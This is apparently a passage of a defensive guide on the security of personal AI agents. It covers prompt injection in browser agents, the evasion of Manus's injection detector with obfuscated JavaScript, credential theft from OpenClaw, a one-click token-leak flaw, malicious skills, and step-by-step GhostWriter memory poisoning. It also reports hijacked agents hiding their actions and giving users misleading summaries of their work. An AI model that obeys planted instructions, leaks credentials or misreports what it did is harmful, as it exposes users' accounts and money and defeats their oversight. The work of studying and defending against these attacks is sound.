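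Invitations continued to work against other products. At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, the security firm Zenity showed one that took over a whole PC through Perplexity's Comet in about five seconds. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* explains that this worked because Comet could read and write files on the computer, a flaw that Perplexity has since fixed. Zenity also used planted text to make Anthropic's browser extension send phishing emails. The extension could also get into accounts protected by one-time codes by waiting for the codes to arrive by email.

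Google's Chrome with Gemini did best in these demonstrations. Zenity could not get it to interfere with files on the user's computer and had trouble making it open a malicious link, but did make it delete servers rented from Amazon. SC Media reports that Google was the only one of the five browser makers to patch every flaw Zenity reported. The others said they could not reproduce some of the flaws, had seen them before or did not think them worth fixing. A security company ran these demonstrations, and SC Media names the products but not their model versions.

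### Getting past the detector in Manus

Salt Labs, a security research group, tested an attack on an agent that does have a detector for planted instructions. The agent, Manus, can connect to Gmail. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reported the results in October 2026.

Salt Labs researchers first sent an email with a hidden instruction, and Manus warned its user that the message was malicious. They found that Manus had already been trying to follow the instruction when a security mechanism interrupted it, so the agent's safety depended on the mechanism detecting the danger in time.

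The researchers next tried to disguise the instruction. After several attempts, they used a rare way of writing the programming language JavaScript with only a small set of characters. Manus ran the code while trying to decode the text, and warned the user only afterwards.

The code was a harmless test statement that produced the expected output, and Salt Labs did not steal anyone's mail. The test mattered because a stranger's email had caused a program to run on the agent's server. TechRadar does not report which model Manus was using. Salt Labs reported the problem through Meta's bug bounty programme, which pays researchers for finding flaws, and says that this technique no longer works. A fix for one disguise does not cover the others, which is why David C objects to filters that look for known attacks.

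An email attack of this kind can reach many people. *2026: The State of Consumer AI*, a Menlo report cited by TechRadar, found that 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email. Only 20% had given them access to financial accounts, but a mailbox may also hold bank statements.

### The four attacks of July 2026

Constantin argues that the four attacks that research teams reported in July share one flaw. All four exploit the access that people give AI systems, but only one clearly relies on an instruction hidden in something the agent reads. In that attack, an outsider emails false instructions that the agent stores in memory and uses later, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026).

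Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, offers nine ready-made tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, calendar or latest Google document. The security firm Manifold Security found that another extension could start one of these tasks by imitating a click on the Claude website, because Claude for Chrome did not check whether a person had made the click. The attacker first had to get a malicious extension into the victim's browser, with permission to run code on that site.

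The Hacker News' *Researchers Say Claude for Chrome Flaw Lets Rogue Extensions Trigger Gmail Reads* (2026) reports that in the default mode, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything. If the user had turned on "Act without asking", the task ran without approval. Manifold rated the severity 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 with "Act without asking" on.

Manifold classed this as indirect prompt injection, although Anthropic had written the instruction that Claude followed and the attacker only chose when to run it. In May, after an earlier flaw, Anthropic had stopped other extensions from giving Claude their own text. The remaining attack worked with the Opus, Sonnet and Fable models. The fault was in the extension's code, so better training against planted instructions would not have helped.

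Manifold proposed a one-line fix that would reject artificial clicks. It had told Anthropic about the problem on 21 May, and Anthropic closed the report, saying it was already tracking the underlying issue. The Hacker News examined the version released on 7 July and found the same weakness, and there was still no patch on 14 July. The articles describe a demonstration, not a theft from real users.

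Hostile extensions are a problem for other AI assistants as well as Claude. In September, The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) reported that researchers had used a single extension to hijack AI features in five browser products. Some of the attacks they demonstrated could reach files, sensors and browser data.

The other two July findings also had causes other than text in an email or on a web page. Katie Paxton-Fear and colleagues showed that fewer than ten malicious training examples could make a model write insecure code, even for new tasks, while it otherwise seemed to work normally. The attacker interferes before anyone uses the model, so carefully controlling what the agent reads does not protect the user from this attack.

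The security firm PromptArmor found that connectors often gain new functions through updates the user doesn't control. Someone might approve a connector that can only read a calendar and later find that it can also change appointments. Vedomosti presents the memory, training and connector findings as research and reports no crimes. It does not identify the models involved or say whether anyone has fixed the problems.

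## How are an agent's passwords, tokens and keys stolen?

A hidden instruction works only while the agent is running and following it, but a thief who copies the agent's credentials can use them from another computer. The agent's detectors and approval buttons have no effect there, and the connected service will usually accept the credentials because they are valid.

*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) sorted the weaknesses in OpenClaw users' reports into standard categories. Failures of access control, such as exposed control panels and weak sign-ins, made up 35.3% of them, and exposure of sensitive data made up 18.4%, ahead of injection attacks. These shares don't measure how often thieves succeed, because people report only what they notice. Some of the access failures didn't involve a thief. One user, for example, complained that the agent had started sending Discord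 and Instagram messages without permission.

### What each credential gives a thief

The value of a stolen credential depends on what it allows (its scope) and how long it works (its lifetime). Services differ, but the usual pattern is as follows.

| Credential | Usual scope | Usual lifetime | Does a new password stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | The whole account, unless the service also asks for a code or other second proof | Until the user changes it | Yes, for new sign-ins |
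| Session cookie | Most of what the signed-in user can do on that website | Hours to months | Only if the website also ends open sessions |
| API key | Whatever the service attached to the key, often including paid use | Often until the owner deletes it | Usually not |
| Access token | The permissions the user approved, such as reading mail | Often about an hour | Often not, but it soon expires |
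| Refresh token | New access tokens with the same permissions | Weeks, months or no fixed limit | Depends on the service |

Someone who copies a session cookie can skip the password and any one-time code, because the website treats the thief's browser as already signed in. The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026) reported that session tokens and API keys for AI services were turning up in the logs of infostealers, which are malicious programs that search a computer for credentials and send them to a criminal.

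An API key is a long string that a program sends with each request to identify the user's account. Someone who runs OpenClaw with an outside model typically has an API key from the model's developer. A thief with that key can use the model at the owner's expense.

Access tokens and refresh tokens usually come as a pair. When a user connects Gmail to an agent, Google lists the permissions the agent wants. If the user agrees, Google issues an access token, which the agent sends with each request to read or change mail. Google can also issue a refresh token, which the agent uses to get a new access token when the old one expires. Nobody has to sign in again, so the agent can keep checking the mailbox while its owner is asleep. A thief with the refresh token can get new access tokens in the same way, but may also need a secret that identifies the agent's software to Google. If the user runs the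 agent themselves, that secret may be in the same folder as the refresh token.

Changing a password doesn't necessarily stop someone from using a stolen token. A token records a permission that the user has already given, so the service accepts it without requiring the password again. Some services check only that an access token is genuine and has not expired, so it can keep working until it expires, even if the user has withdrawn permission. Whether a password change cancels a refresh token depends on the service's policy. Google cancels refresh tokens that include access to Gmail, but one that covers only the user's calendar can keep working.

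### One hour or a whole mailbox

Suppose a thief's program can copy ten messages a second from a mailbox that contains 20,000. The thief might steal a one-hour access token that can only read mail and has 40 minutes left, or a refresh token that gives full control of the mailbox. The owner might not discover the theft of the refresh token for 90 days.

| | One-hour, read-only access token | Refresh token for the whole mailbox |
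|---|---|---|
| Time available | 40 minutes | 90 days, using about 2,160 one-hour access tokens in turn |
| Old mail | All 20,000 messages, in about 33 minutes | All 20,000 messages |
| New mail | Whatever arrives in the 40 minutes | Everything that arrives in the 90 days |
| Sending and deleting | Neither | Both, in the user's name |
| Password resets for other accounts | The thief can request one and read the email, but cannot hide it | The thief can do this at any time and delete the email afterwards |

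The token's short lifetime protects mail that has not arrived yet, but it does little for mail already in the mailbox. With a narrower scope, such as the calendar only, the stolen token would not have let the thief read any mail. A thief can also use the read-only token to reset the password of a shopping account, and keep that account after the token expires.

A stolen access token would probably expire before the owner noticed the theft. A stolen refresh token would keep working until the owner or the service cancelled it, so discovering the theft quickly matters a great deal.

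### Files on the user's computer

An agent that works unattended must be able to read its credentials without anyone typing them in. OpenClaw keeps a folder of API keys, access tokens and service passwords for this purpose, according to Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable*. Even OpenClaw 2.0 does not encrypt its secret store. Malware running under the user's account can usually read whatever the agent can read there.

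In February 2026 the security firm Hudson Rock described an infostealer that had taken a victim's OpenClaw files. The Hacker News' *Infostealer Steals OpenClaw AI Agent Configuration Files and Gateway Tokens* (2026) reports that it was probably a variant of Vidar, a ready-made infostealer that criminals have used since 2018. The malware searched the computer for certain file types and folder names, and OpenClaw's files matched, even though it had no component designed to target them.

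The malware took a configuration file containing the victim's email address and the token for OpenClaw's gateway, the program that connects the agent's parts. It also took the private key that identified the victim's device to OpenClaw. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infostealer Targets OpenClaw to Loot Victim's Digital Life*, it took the agent's memory files too, which probably contained daily activity logs, calendar events and private messages. A password thief would not normally get this information, which a fraudster could use to write a convincing message to the victim's family or bank.

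This was one infection, and neither article reports that anyone used the stolen files. The gateway token would let a thief connect from elsewhere only if the victim's gateway was reachable over the internet. A thief could also use it to pose as the victim's own software in requests to the gateway. Hudson Rock's own AI system produced the warning that the files could lead to a "total compromise" of the victim's digital identity. Hudson Rock's prediction that criminals will write special tools for OpenClaw files is plausible, because they have already done so for Chrome and Telegram.

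As well as using malware, attackers could get unencrypted keys from OpenClaw through prompt injection, according to researchers at the network company Cisco quoted in eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet*. The agent has permission to open its own folder, so an attacker could plant an instruction for it to read out a key.

People who use a hosted agent don't have a folder like this on their computers, but an infostealer can copy the browser cookie that keeps them signed in to the agent.

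### Control panels open to the internet

OpenClaw's gateway has a control panel that the user opens in a browser. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) calls the gateway the "trust broker" between the other components, and an attacker who takes it over can reach everything it connects. The panel is safest when only the user's own computer can open it, but many people put it on the public internet so they could reach their agent from anywhere.

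In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, João Cruz of the security company Bitsight explains how this happened. People often rented a cheap cloud server, installed OpenClaw and set it to accept connections from other machines. The panel then would not work over an ordinary web connection. Some users turned off the check that blocked them. Others installed a reverse proxy, a program that receives requests from the internet and passes them on to the gateway. The gateway treated these requests as local and could accept them without a password. Even when OpenClaw required a password or token, it allowed one that was a single letter long.

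The proxy problem left real installations exposed. Jamieson O'Reilly of the security firm Dvuln checked several dozen by hand and found eight with no protection, according to the Russian magazine Xakep (2026). An unprotected panel could give a visitor API keys, access tokens and old conversations, and let them run commands. On one panel, O'Reilly found what a stranger would have needed to link a new phone to the owner's Signal account and read its messages.

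Several organisations tried to count the exposed installations by scanning the internet. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* searched for the title of the control panel's web page. Cruz's team scanned OpenClaw's usual network port every day and counted each distinct installation once. SecurityScorecard, which rates companies' security, found 24,034 installations by searching for page titles, then found many more by searching for the small icon that the panel displays in a browser tab. In March, the blog CyberDesserts searched Censys data using a broader method that recognises the software from its responses (*What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, 2026).

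| Source | Date in 2026 | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | Panels with a matching page title | 21,639 |
| Cruz | 27 January to 8 February | Distinct installations on the usual port, over the whole period | More than 30,000 |
| Techzine, on SecurityScorecard's scan | February | Installations with a matching icon | 40,214 |
| CyberDesserts, using Censys data | 31 March | Live installations that matched the software's responses | 63,070 |

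A stranger could find all the installations in these counts but could not necessarily get into them all. Censys notes that most of those it saw still required a token. SecurityScorecard judged that 12,812 of the installations it found, about a third, were open to an attack that would let an outsider run commands on the machine. The scans also can't show how many installations belonged to private individuals, companies, or people experimenting with empty accounts.

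It is also unclear whether exposure rose or fell. CyberDesserts argues that it fell by about 53% between February and the end of March, but this compares a SecurityScorecard figure of 135,000 with a Censys figure of 63,070. Censys's own count nearly tripled after January, but its two figures came from different searches.

The sources also disagree about the cause. Techzine reports SecurityScorecard's view that OpenClaw accepted connections from any network by default. Censys found that it accepted only local connections by default, and Cruz describes a setup step in which the user chooses. The account from Censys and Cruz seems more likely, since both describe the software and its setup. The cause affects who is responsible, because the developer chooses a dangerous default, while a user who switches off a protection has had at least some warning. But a user who follows an online video may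 not understand the warning, and the developer can decide whether the software accepts a one-letter password.

Attackers look for these panels. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which runs decoy servers to observe attacks, recorded 52 queries for OpenClaw and other AI tools between 10 March and 13 April. Cruz quotes the operators of another decoy, who saw the first probes within minutes. Some of those attackers ignored the AI model and tried to get past the gateway's sign-in or send it commands directly. These probes are not evidence that anything was stolen, and in SecurityScorecard's account of its scan, one of its executives described active exploitation as a matter of time.

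### The one-click flaw

In January 2026, a flaw in OpenClaw could leak its token when a victim clicked a link, even if the installation accepted only local connections and so kept its panel off the internet. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-25253 in a public catalogue of software flaws. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) describes the flaw and rates its severity 8.8 out of 10.

1. The control panel needed to know the address of its gateway, and it accepted an address contained in a web link without checking it.
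2. When the victim clicked a malicious link or visited a malicious page, the panel opened in the browser and connected automatically to the attacker's address.
3. The panel sent the stored gateway token as part of that connection.
4. The attacker used the token to connect to the victim's real gateway, change its safety settings and run commands on the computer.

A local-only gateway did not prevent the theft, because the victim's own browser made the outgoing connection. The AI model played no part in the theft, so even one that resisted every prompt injection would not have prevented it. The guide *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes the result as complete control of the victim's OpenClaw.

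The developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, which The Hacker News (2026) dates to 30 January. Researchers published the details a few days later. Users had to install the fix themselves, and Techzine reports that most of the exposed installations SecurityScorecard found were still running older versions. An update can't retrieve a token that has already leaked, so a user who had clicked such a link would also need a new token.

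There is little sign that criminals used the flaw widely. On 3 February the American cybersecurity agency CISA recorded in MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) that there was a proof of concept, a demonstration that the attack works. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* found no confirmed widespread exploitation. Both assessments are early, and a victim might not have noticed a theft that took a fraction of a second.

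It was also one of many flaws. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* counted 470 security advisories about OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April, in three waves of 73, 150 and 247. Researchers were paying the project unusual attention, so the rising numbers don't mean the software was getting worse. But a user who installed the January fix and then stopped updating would have missed hundreds of later warnings. In one case that Wang and colleagues cite, the firm Oasis Security found that a malicious web page could hijack an OpenClaw agent on the visitor's computer during ordinary browsing.

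### Malicious skills and careless ones

A skill often has the same access as the agent that uses it, including to stored credentials. A malicious skill is meant to cause harm, while a vulnerable one may be an honest author's work with a mistake that leaks a secret or lets someone else gain access. Researchers have published alarming figures about both, and readers can easily mistake a count of vulnerable skills for a count of malicious ones.

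Koi Security counted 341 malicious skills on ClawHub. The audit's title, listed by the SANS Internet Storm Center, credits the discovery to "the bot they were targeting", which suggests that an OpenClaw agent helped to find them. Cisco's researchers examined one third-party skill in more detail and found that it sent data to an outsider and used prompt injection, without the user's knowledge. One skill can't show how common the problem is, but Cisco also criticised the marketplace for not vetting submissions adequately.

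OpenClaw's maintainers then arranged for VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware, to check skills on ClawHub. Criminals soon adapted. The Hacker News reports that a group called OpenSourceMalware found skills that contained no malware but lured users to imitation OpenClaw websites that supplied it. A scanner that examined only the skill would not detect this. In June, about four months after the scanning agreement, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported more malicious skills, two of which carried infostealers for Mac computers. Such malware can steal far more than the credentials the skill was supposed to use.

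Carelessly written skills can leak credentials even if they contain no malware. Suppose a skill's instructions have the agent include an API key in each request to a weather service. The model has to process the key as text, so the key goes to whoever hosts the model and may remain in logs or in the agent's memory. Someone who later gains access to any of these can copy the key. Some newer sign-in designs avoid this by keeping passwords out of the text the model processes.

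The security firm Snyk found more than 280 skills on ClawHub that leaked credentials or other sensitive data. Deng and colleagues describe legitimate skills that exposed API keys and access tokens while running. They add that OpenClaw lets users turn off both the sandbox and the check that an add-on is genuine, which makes such mistakes more dangerous.

Deng and colleagues report that the largest audit, by Liu and colleagues, found vulnerabilities in about 26% of community-made skills. Wang and colleagues give the same share for about 31,000 publicly available agent skills but credit the finding to Cisco. If both are describing the same audit, it found roughly 8,000 skills with at least one vulnerability. These skills are not necessarily malicious, and their vulnerabilities may be hard to exploit or unrelated to credentials. The 26% figure covers agent skills in general, so it may not hold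 for ClawHub.

Malicious and carelessly written skills need different responses. A marketplace can ban a malicious skill's author and remove all of their uploads. A careless author may be willing to fix a skill once someone explains the mistake, but users can't easily spot the mistake in advance because the skill works as described.

### Companies that hold many users' tokens

Attacks through malware, exposed panels and bad skills generally compromise one user's installation at a time, even when a criminal repeats them thousands of times. But a company that stores tokens for all its customers can have every token stolen in one incident.

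Moltbook, an online forum for AI agents, exposed its database within days of its launch in January 2026. Its founder said AI had written all of its code. The site kept its data with Supabase, a company that hosts databases, and the code that every visitor's browser downloaded included a database key. Supabase expects that key to be public, and it is harmless if the site's owner has set rules about which records each visitor may see. Moltbook had set none. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security firm Wiz reports that its researchers found the key within minutes and could then read and change the whole database.

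Moltbook's exposed database contained API tokens for 1.5 million agents belonging to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 agents per person. It also held 35,000 email addresses. An outsider with an agent's token could post and send messages on Moltbook as that agent. The token did not give access to the owner's mailbox or computer, which limited how serious the exposure was.

The database could also have caused harm beyond Moltbook. It held 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which included OpenAI API keys in plain text. Anyone who copied a key could have used its owner's OpenAI account, through no fault of OpenAI. Outsiders could also edit any post on the site, so an attacker could have planted instructions in a popular post for thousands of agents to read, using prompt injection to attack people's own computers.

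Wiz contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and the site closed the last gap by 01:00 the next day. This took several attempts because each fix revealed another exposed part. The quick response limited any later theft, but someone could already have copied the data. O'Reilly found the same mistake independently, so others could have too.

In August 2025, attackers used tokens stolen from Drift, Salesloft's chat assistant for sales teams, to copy data from hundreds of Salesforce accounts. Businesses use Salesforce to keep records about their customers, and those that used Drift had given it tokens for their Salesforce accounts. The attackers did not have to guess any customer's password or deceive any employee, because each customer had already authorised Drift's access.

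The Drift theft affected businesses, so it is not evidence that anyone has stolen credentials from users of personal agents in this way. Businesses also have security staff who can examine access records, while most people at home do not. But a hosted personal agent depends on a similar arrangement, because somebody has to store credentials that work without the user if the agent is to read mail or book travel while the user is away. Muse's separate virtual computers should stop one user's agent from reaching another user's accounts, but they may not stop an intruder who gains control of the systems that run them all.

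A self-run agent doesn't keep its tokens in a provider's store, but it still sends text to other companies. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers stole prompts, the text that customers send to AI models, from three companies that host models. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many such companies, removed 125 of their connections from its list of connections that qualify as keeping no data. There is no report that the attackers took a store of tokens. But if a user's agent had a careless skill that put an API key in every prompt, the stolen text could have included the key.

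## What happens after a takeover, and how does the user recover?

An attacker can get into an agent with a planted instruction or a stolen key, but the user's losses depend mostly on what the attacker does next. Some attacks keep working even after the user deletes the email that started them.

### The stages of an attack

*The Promptware Kill Chain* divides attacks that use planted text into seven stages and applies them to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. An attack can skip stages or combine them. The last column of this table comes from counting the entries in the paper's catalogue.

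| Stage | What it means for a personal agent | Attacks that reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The agent reads the planted text | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model past its training or its rules | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The hijacked agent looks for files, accounts and tools it can use | 1 |
| Persistence | The instruction survives to affect the agent again | 17 |
| Command and control | The attacker can send the agent new orders | 2 |
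| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other apps, agents or people | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The attacker steals, destroys or alters something | 36 |

One passage in the paper implies that 18 attacks reached persistence, but the paper's totals for how many stages each attack reached only add up if the number is 17. No attack reached more than five stages. The catalogue contains prominent cases, many of them researchers' demonstrations, so it doesn't show that about half of real attacks reach persistence.

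In nine of the 17 attacks, the planted text stayed in a mailbox, document or similar store, where the agent might find it again. Six changed the agent's own memory or settings, which can affect every later conversation. One stayed in a code repository, and one lasted only for the current session. When the planted text is only in an email or invitation, the user can end the attack by deleting it. But this doesn't remove a copy in the agent's memory, which, as Wang and colleagues point out, can influence the agent long after the original source has gone.

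Few attacks in the catalogue involve reconnaissance because most attackers decided in advance what they wanted. A capable agent may still search without detailed instructions, as the OpenClaw agent did in Triggs's test when it picked out a bank statement.

An attacker with command and control can give a compromised agent new orders at any time. In a demonstration from October 2024, a web page planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory to keep checking for new commands on a page on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Other attackers have used an agent to install ordinary malware, which no longer needs the agent and would remain after the agent's memory was cleared.

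The most common final action was sending data out. An attacker with access to the user's mail can also imitate the user's writing style in messages to other people, who may be unable to tell. The clearest theft of money in the catalogue was of about $47,000 in cryptocurrency, taken in November 2024 from Freysa, an agent that controlled a wallet but was not anyone's personal agent.

### How GhostWriter poisons a memory

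Memory poisoning means planting text in an agent's stored memory so that it affects later sessions. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, describe an attack of this kind called GhostWriter, which they developed at New Mexico State University. The attacker can send the user email or calendar invitations but has no access to the agent or its memory. One of their examples works like this:

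1. The attacker chooses a request that the user will probably make later, such as asking the agent to email a particular colleague.
2. The attacker sends an ordinary-looking message claiming that the colleague's address has changed. Memory systems often look for stored text that resembles the user's request, so the attacker words the message to resemble it too.
3. The agent reads the message and saves the new address. Nothing harmful has happened yet, and the user may never open the message.
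4. Later, the user asks the agent to email the colleague. The software searches the agent's memory and gives the model the false address along with the request.
5. The agent sends the email to the attacker.

The user's request in step 4 is genuine, and the agent appears to carry it out. A detector that examines only the current conversation would not find a stranger's email there.

Torres and colleagues tested GhostWriter on five memory systems from research and open-source projects: A-Mem, Mem0, ExpeL, Letta and MemoryOS. None was built as a personal assistant, so the researchers adapted them and gave them simulated email and calendar tools. They ran each system with four models: GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Flash and the small Llama 3.1 8B. After each agent had processed five days of invented office messages, the researchers tried 16 attack scenarios, five times each.

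The agents saved the planted content about 98% of the time, and it changed their later behaviour about 60% of the time. ExpeL was the least vulnerable, with rates between 28% and 63% depending on the model. ExpeL stores records of past tasks, and the researchers think the model treated these as examples rather than facts.

Polite wording made the attack hard to detect. When the researchers asked a ChatGPT model to look for prompt injection, it recognised 85% of the messages that gave direct orders but only 6% of those that stated false facts or made polite requests. Messages about a new email address are usually genuine, so better recognition of suspicious phrases would not help much. The agent would have to check the claim with the colleague.

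The researchers' proposed defence, AM-Sentry, checks memories twice. Before the agent saves a memory, a model scores it on questions such as who sent it, whether it contradicts other memories and whether it could redirect the user's messages. Ordinary code then accepts or rejects the memory based on the scores. In the strictest version, a second model also looks for signs that the attacker has fooled the first. When a memory is later retrieved, another check can remove it before the agent reads it.

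With the strictest version of AM-Sentry and both checks, the attack succeeded less than 12% of the time on average with three of the models, and 20% with Llama. The agents did their ordinary work only slightly worse. But the simulated attackers did not know about AM-Sentry or try to get round it. A real attacker could study the defence and adjust the message, so attacks would probably succeed more often in practice. The researchers also chose the weights in AM-Sentry's scoring formulas by intuition.

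Some press coverage made GhostWriter sound more dangerous than the experiment showed. Blaze Media's *Bad guys can make your chatbot steal your private data* (2026) claimed that GhostWriter could log in to a bank account, transfer money, steal passwords and lie dormant for years. The researchers tested none of this. They did not attack a real person or a consumer product, and their simulated tools covered only email and calendars. Blaze Media also reassured readers that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok were simple chatbots, but this offers little reassurance to someone who has since connected a dot or a Grok Bot to their mailbox.

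### Tests on OpenClaw

The evidence is stronger for software that people actually use. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw and similar agents by sending them emails through a working mail server. It counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved a false memory, did not tell the user and acted on the memory in a later session. The false memories were about topics such as health, money and computer security.

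The researchers trained a model to write the attack emails by practising on an imitation agent, then tried each email once on the real software. OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 failed in 87.5% of 56 test cases when it checked the mailbox in the background, and in 75% when the user had asked it to check. Anthropic's Claude Code SDK, a toolkit for building agents, failed with the Sonnet 4.6 model in 71.4% of cases in the background and 48.2% at the user's request. Simple attacks that told the agent to silently save something never fully succeeded against either combination of software and model.

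These percentages apply only to false memories already known to change OpenClaw's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues inserted the memories from 200 cases by hand, kept the 108 cases where the behaviour changed, and drew their test cases from those. The attack also took far more preparation than a bulk email scam, although a criminal who had trained such a model could reuse it with little extra effort.

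### Spread to contacts and other agents

A hijacked agent can send fraudulent messages to the user's contacts and spread the attacker's instruction to other people's agents. In March 2024, researchers demonstrated Morris II, a worm for email assistants. It made an assistant copy the attacker's text into outgoing mail, so that a recipient's assistant would read the text and do the same. ZombieAgent, demonstrated against ChatGPT in January 2026, combined this kind of copying with an instruction stored in the agent's memory.

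The worm spreads further only if a recipient has an agent that reads the message, follows its instructions and can send mail. A recipient who reads every outgoing message before approving it will usually stop the worm. All three attacks that *The Promptware Kill Chain* classifies as worms were demonstrations, so they are not evidence of an outbreak among personal agents.

Agents can also infect each other without email, through a shared document, calendar or memory store. One agent can write the planted text there and the other can read it later. If a family shares a calendar, one person's agent might be cleaned and then compromised again by an entry it had added for someone else before the cleanup.

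More often, the attack spreads between apps that belong to the same person. Several of the 11 attacks that reached lateral movement used the agent's existing permissions to open another program or service. In one demonstration against Perplexity's Comet browser, text planted on GitHub led the browser to take data from Gmail and send phishing messages. The user therefore has to check every account the agent could reach, even if the attack began in only one.

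### Why a takeover is hard to notice

A hijacked agent uses the connection the user set up and works from its usual computer, so there is no unusual sign-in, such as one from another country, that might raise suspicion. Its actions also resemble the work the user gave it. Someone who asks an agent to manage a mailbox expects it to open, move and send hundreds of messages, so one more is unlikely to attract attention.

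The user often learns what the agent has done only from the agent's own summary, which an attacker can influence. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition to attack agents. In 34 of its 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final message also met conditions such as hiding what had happened. In one scenario, a marketing email made an assistant mark the most important message, about a contract deadline, as read and leave it out of an otherwise normal-looking list of urgent emails.

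Competitors made 8,648 successful attacks in about 272,000 attempts. They had a large advantage over most real attackers because they could see the earlier conversation and knew which action they had to cause. But the competition showed that an agent can do harm and then give the user a misleading account of its work. Dziemian and colleagues add that many products display a history of the agent's actions, but these logs are too long and complicated for most people to check.

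Background work is even harder to follow. OpenClaw can wake at set times, check the mailbox and contact the user only if it finds something urgent. If it saves a false memory during one of these checks, the user may see no message.

As a simple countermeasure, Zhang and colleagues had the user ask the agent what it had checked and what actions it had taken. With OpenClaw and GPT-5.4, this cut the rate of fully successful attacks from 75% to 1.8%, mostly because the agent's answer revealed the attack. Asking helps, but the agent had still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases, so a user who gets a worrying answer also has to remove the memory. With Claude Code SDK and Sonnet 4.6, 23.2% of attacks succeeded even when the user asked.

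Agents with cleaner output may make this problem worse. One model, MiniMax-M2.5, often exposed the attack because it mistakenly showed its reasoning to the user. The attack was harder to notice with models that reported only their results.

### Signs to check outside the agent

Because the agent's own account may be false, the user should look for evidence in the connected services, preferably on a device the agent cannot control. Useful signs include:

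- Messages in the sent or deleted folders that the user did not write or ask for, and replies to messages that are not there.
- New forwarding addresses or filters in the mail settings, especially filters that delete or hide messages.
- Unfamiliar devices, locations or apps in an account's list of recent access.
- Password reset emails, one-time codes or security alerts that the user did not request.
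- Unknown payments, new payees or changed delivery addresses.
- A sudden increase in charges from the company that supplies the model.
- Calendar events, shared files or scheduled tasks that nobody in the household recognises.
- A friend or colleague who asks about a strange message.

When a thief uses a stolen token on another computer, the access is more likely to stand out in a service's access list than a hijacked agent's, which looks normal. Finding nothing suspicious is only weak evidence of safety, because reading mail leaves few traces and an attacker who can delete messages can also delete alerts. It helps to have banks and other important accounts send alerts to a phone whose messages the agent cannot read.

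### Recovery in order

The order of these steps matters because some destroy evidence and others fail if the attacker still has access. If money is missing, the user should call the bank first, because the bank may be able to stop a payment and a late report can increase the user's loss.

1. **Stop the agent.** This ends its actions while the user investigates. The user should pause it but not delete it yet, because its memory and task history may show what happened. The user also should not ask the agent to clean up after itself, since it may still be following the attacker.
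2. **Revoke its tokens at each service.** The user should do this from a clean device, meaning one that the agent never controlled and that shows no sign of malware. Email comes first, because an attacker can use it to reset other passwords. A quick screenshot of the list of connected apps preserves evidence before the entries disappear. Removing a connector in the agent's own settings may delete only the agent's copy of the token and leave a thief's copy working, so the user needs to go to Google, Microsoft or whichever company issued it. The user should also cancel and replace any API keys.
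3. **End all sessions and change the passwords.** Signing out every device makes most copied cookies useless. On an infected computer, malware could capture the new password as the user types it. The user should also check the account's recovery address, phone number and sign-in methods, because an attacker may have added their own.
4. **Save the logs.** Once the attacker has lost access, there is time to download records from the agent, the mail service and the bank. They may show when the attack began and which data left. Services delete some records after a few weeks, and rebuilding the agent may destroy others.
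5. **Look for anything the attacker left behind.** This includes mail rules, scheduled tasks, skills, shared documents and the agent's memory, as well as the email or invitation that started the attack. Any of these could restart it or continue to leak data after the user has replaced every password.
6. **Notify banks and contacts.** Banks need to know about exposed account details even if no money has moved. Contacts should hear about it by phone or through another account the agent could not use. They need to know which messages were false, particularly any that changed an address or payment details, and those with agents of their own should delete the messages without letting an agent process them.
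7. **Rebuild before reconnecting.** A new agent should start with an empty memory. If the user restores an old backup, the poisoned memory may come back with it. Connecting one account at a time, with permission only to read at first, makes any remaining problem easier to trace.

The recovery steps are the same for hosted and self-run agents, but users of hosted agents depend more on the provider, while people who run their own have to do more of the technical work.

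| Task | Hosted agent | Self-run agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stop it | Pause it in the provider's app. If that fails, cut off its access at each connected service | Disconnect the computer from the network, or block a rented server's connections |
| Cancel credentials | Revoke tokens at each service, then sign out all devices from the provider account and change its password | Revoke tokens at each service and replace everything in the agent's folder, including the model's API key and the gateway token |
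| Save evidence | Download what the app shows and ask the provider for the rest | Copy the agent's folder and logs to a separate drive, remembering that an intruder may have altered them |
| Check memory and tasks | Use the provider's settings, which may not show everything | Read the agent's files and databases directly |
| Rebuild | Delete the agent and its cloud computer, then create a new one | Erase the computer and reinstall everything if the attacker could have run commands |

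Hosted products can make some of these tasks awkward. Clearing a dot's memories requires deleting the dot, so its owner needs to save the evidence first. If one of a user's Grok Bots is compromised, the user has to treat all of them as compromised, because they share a computer.

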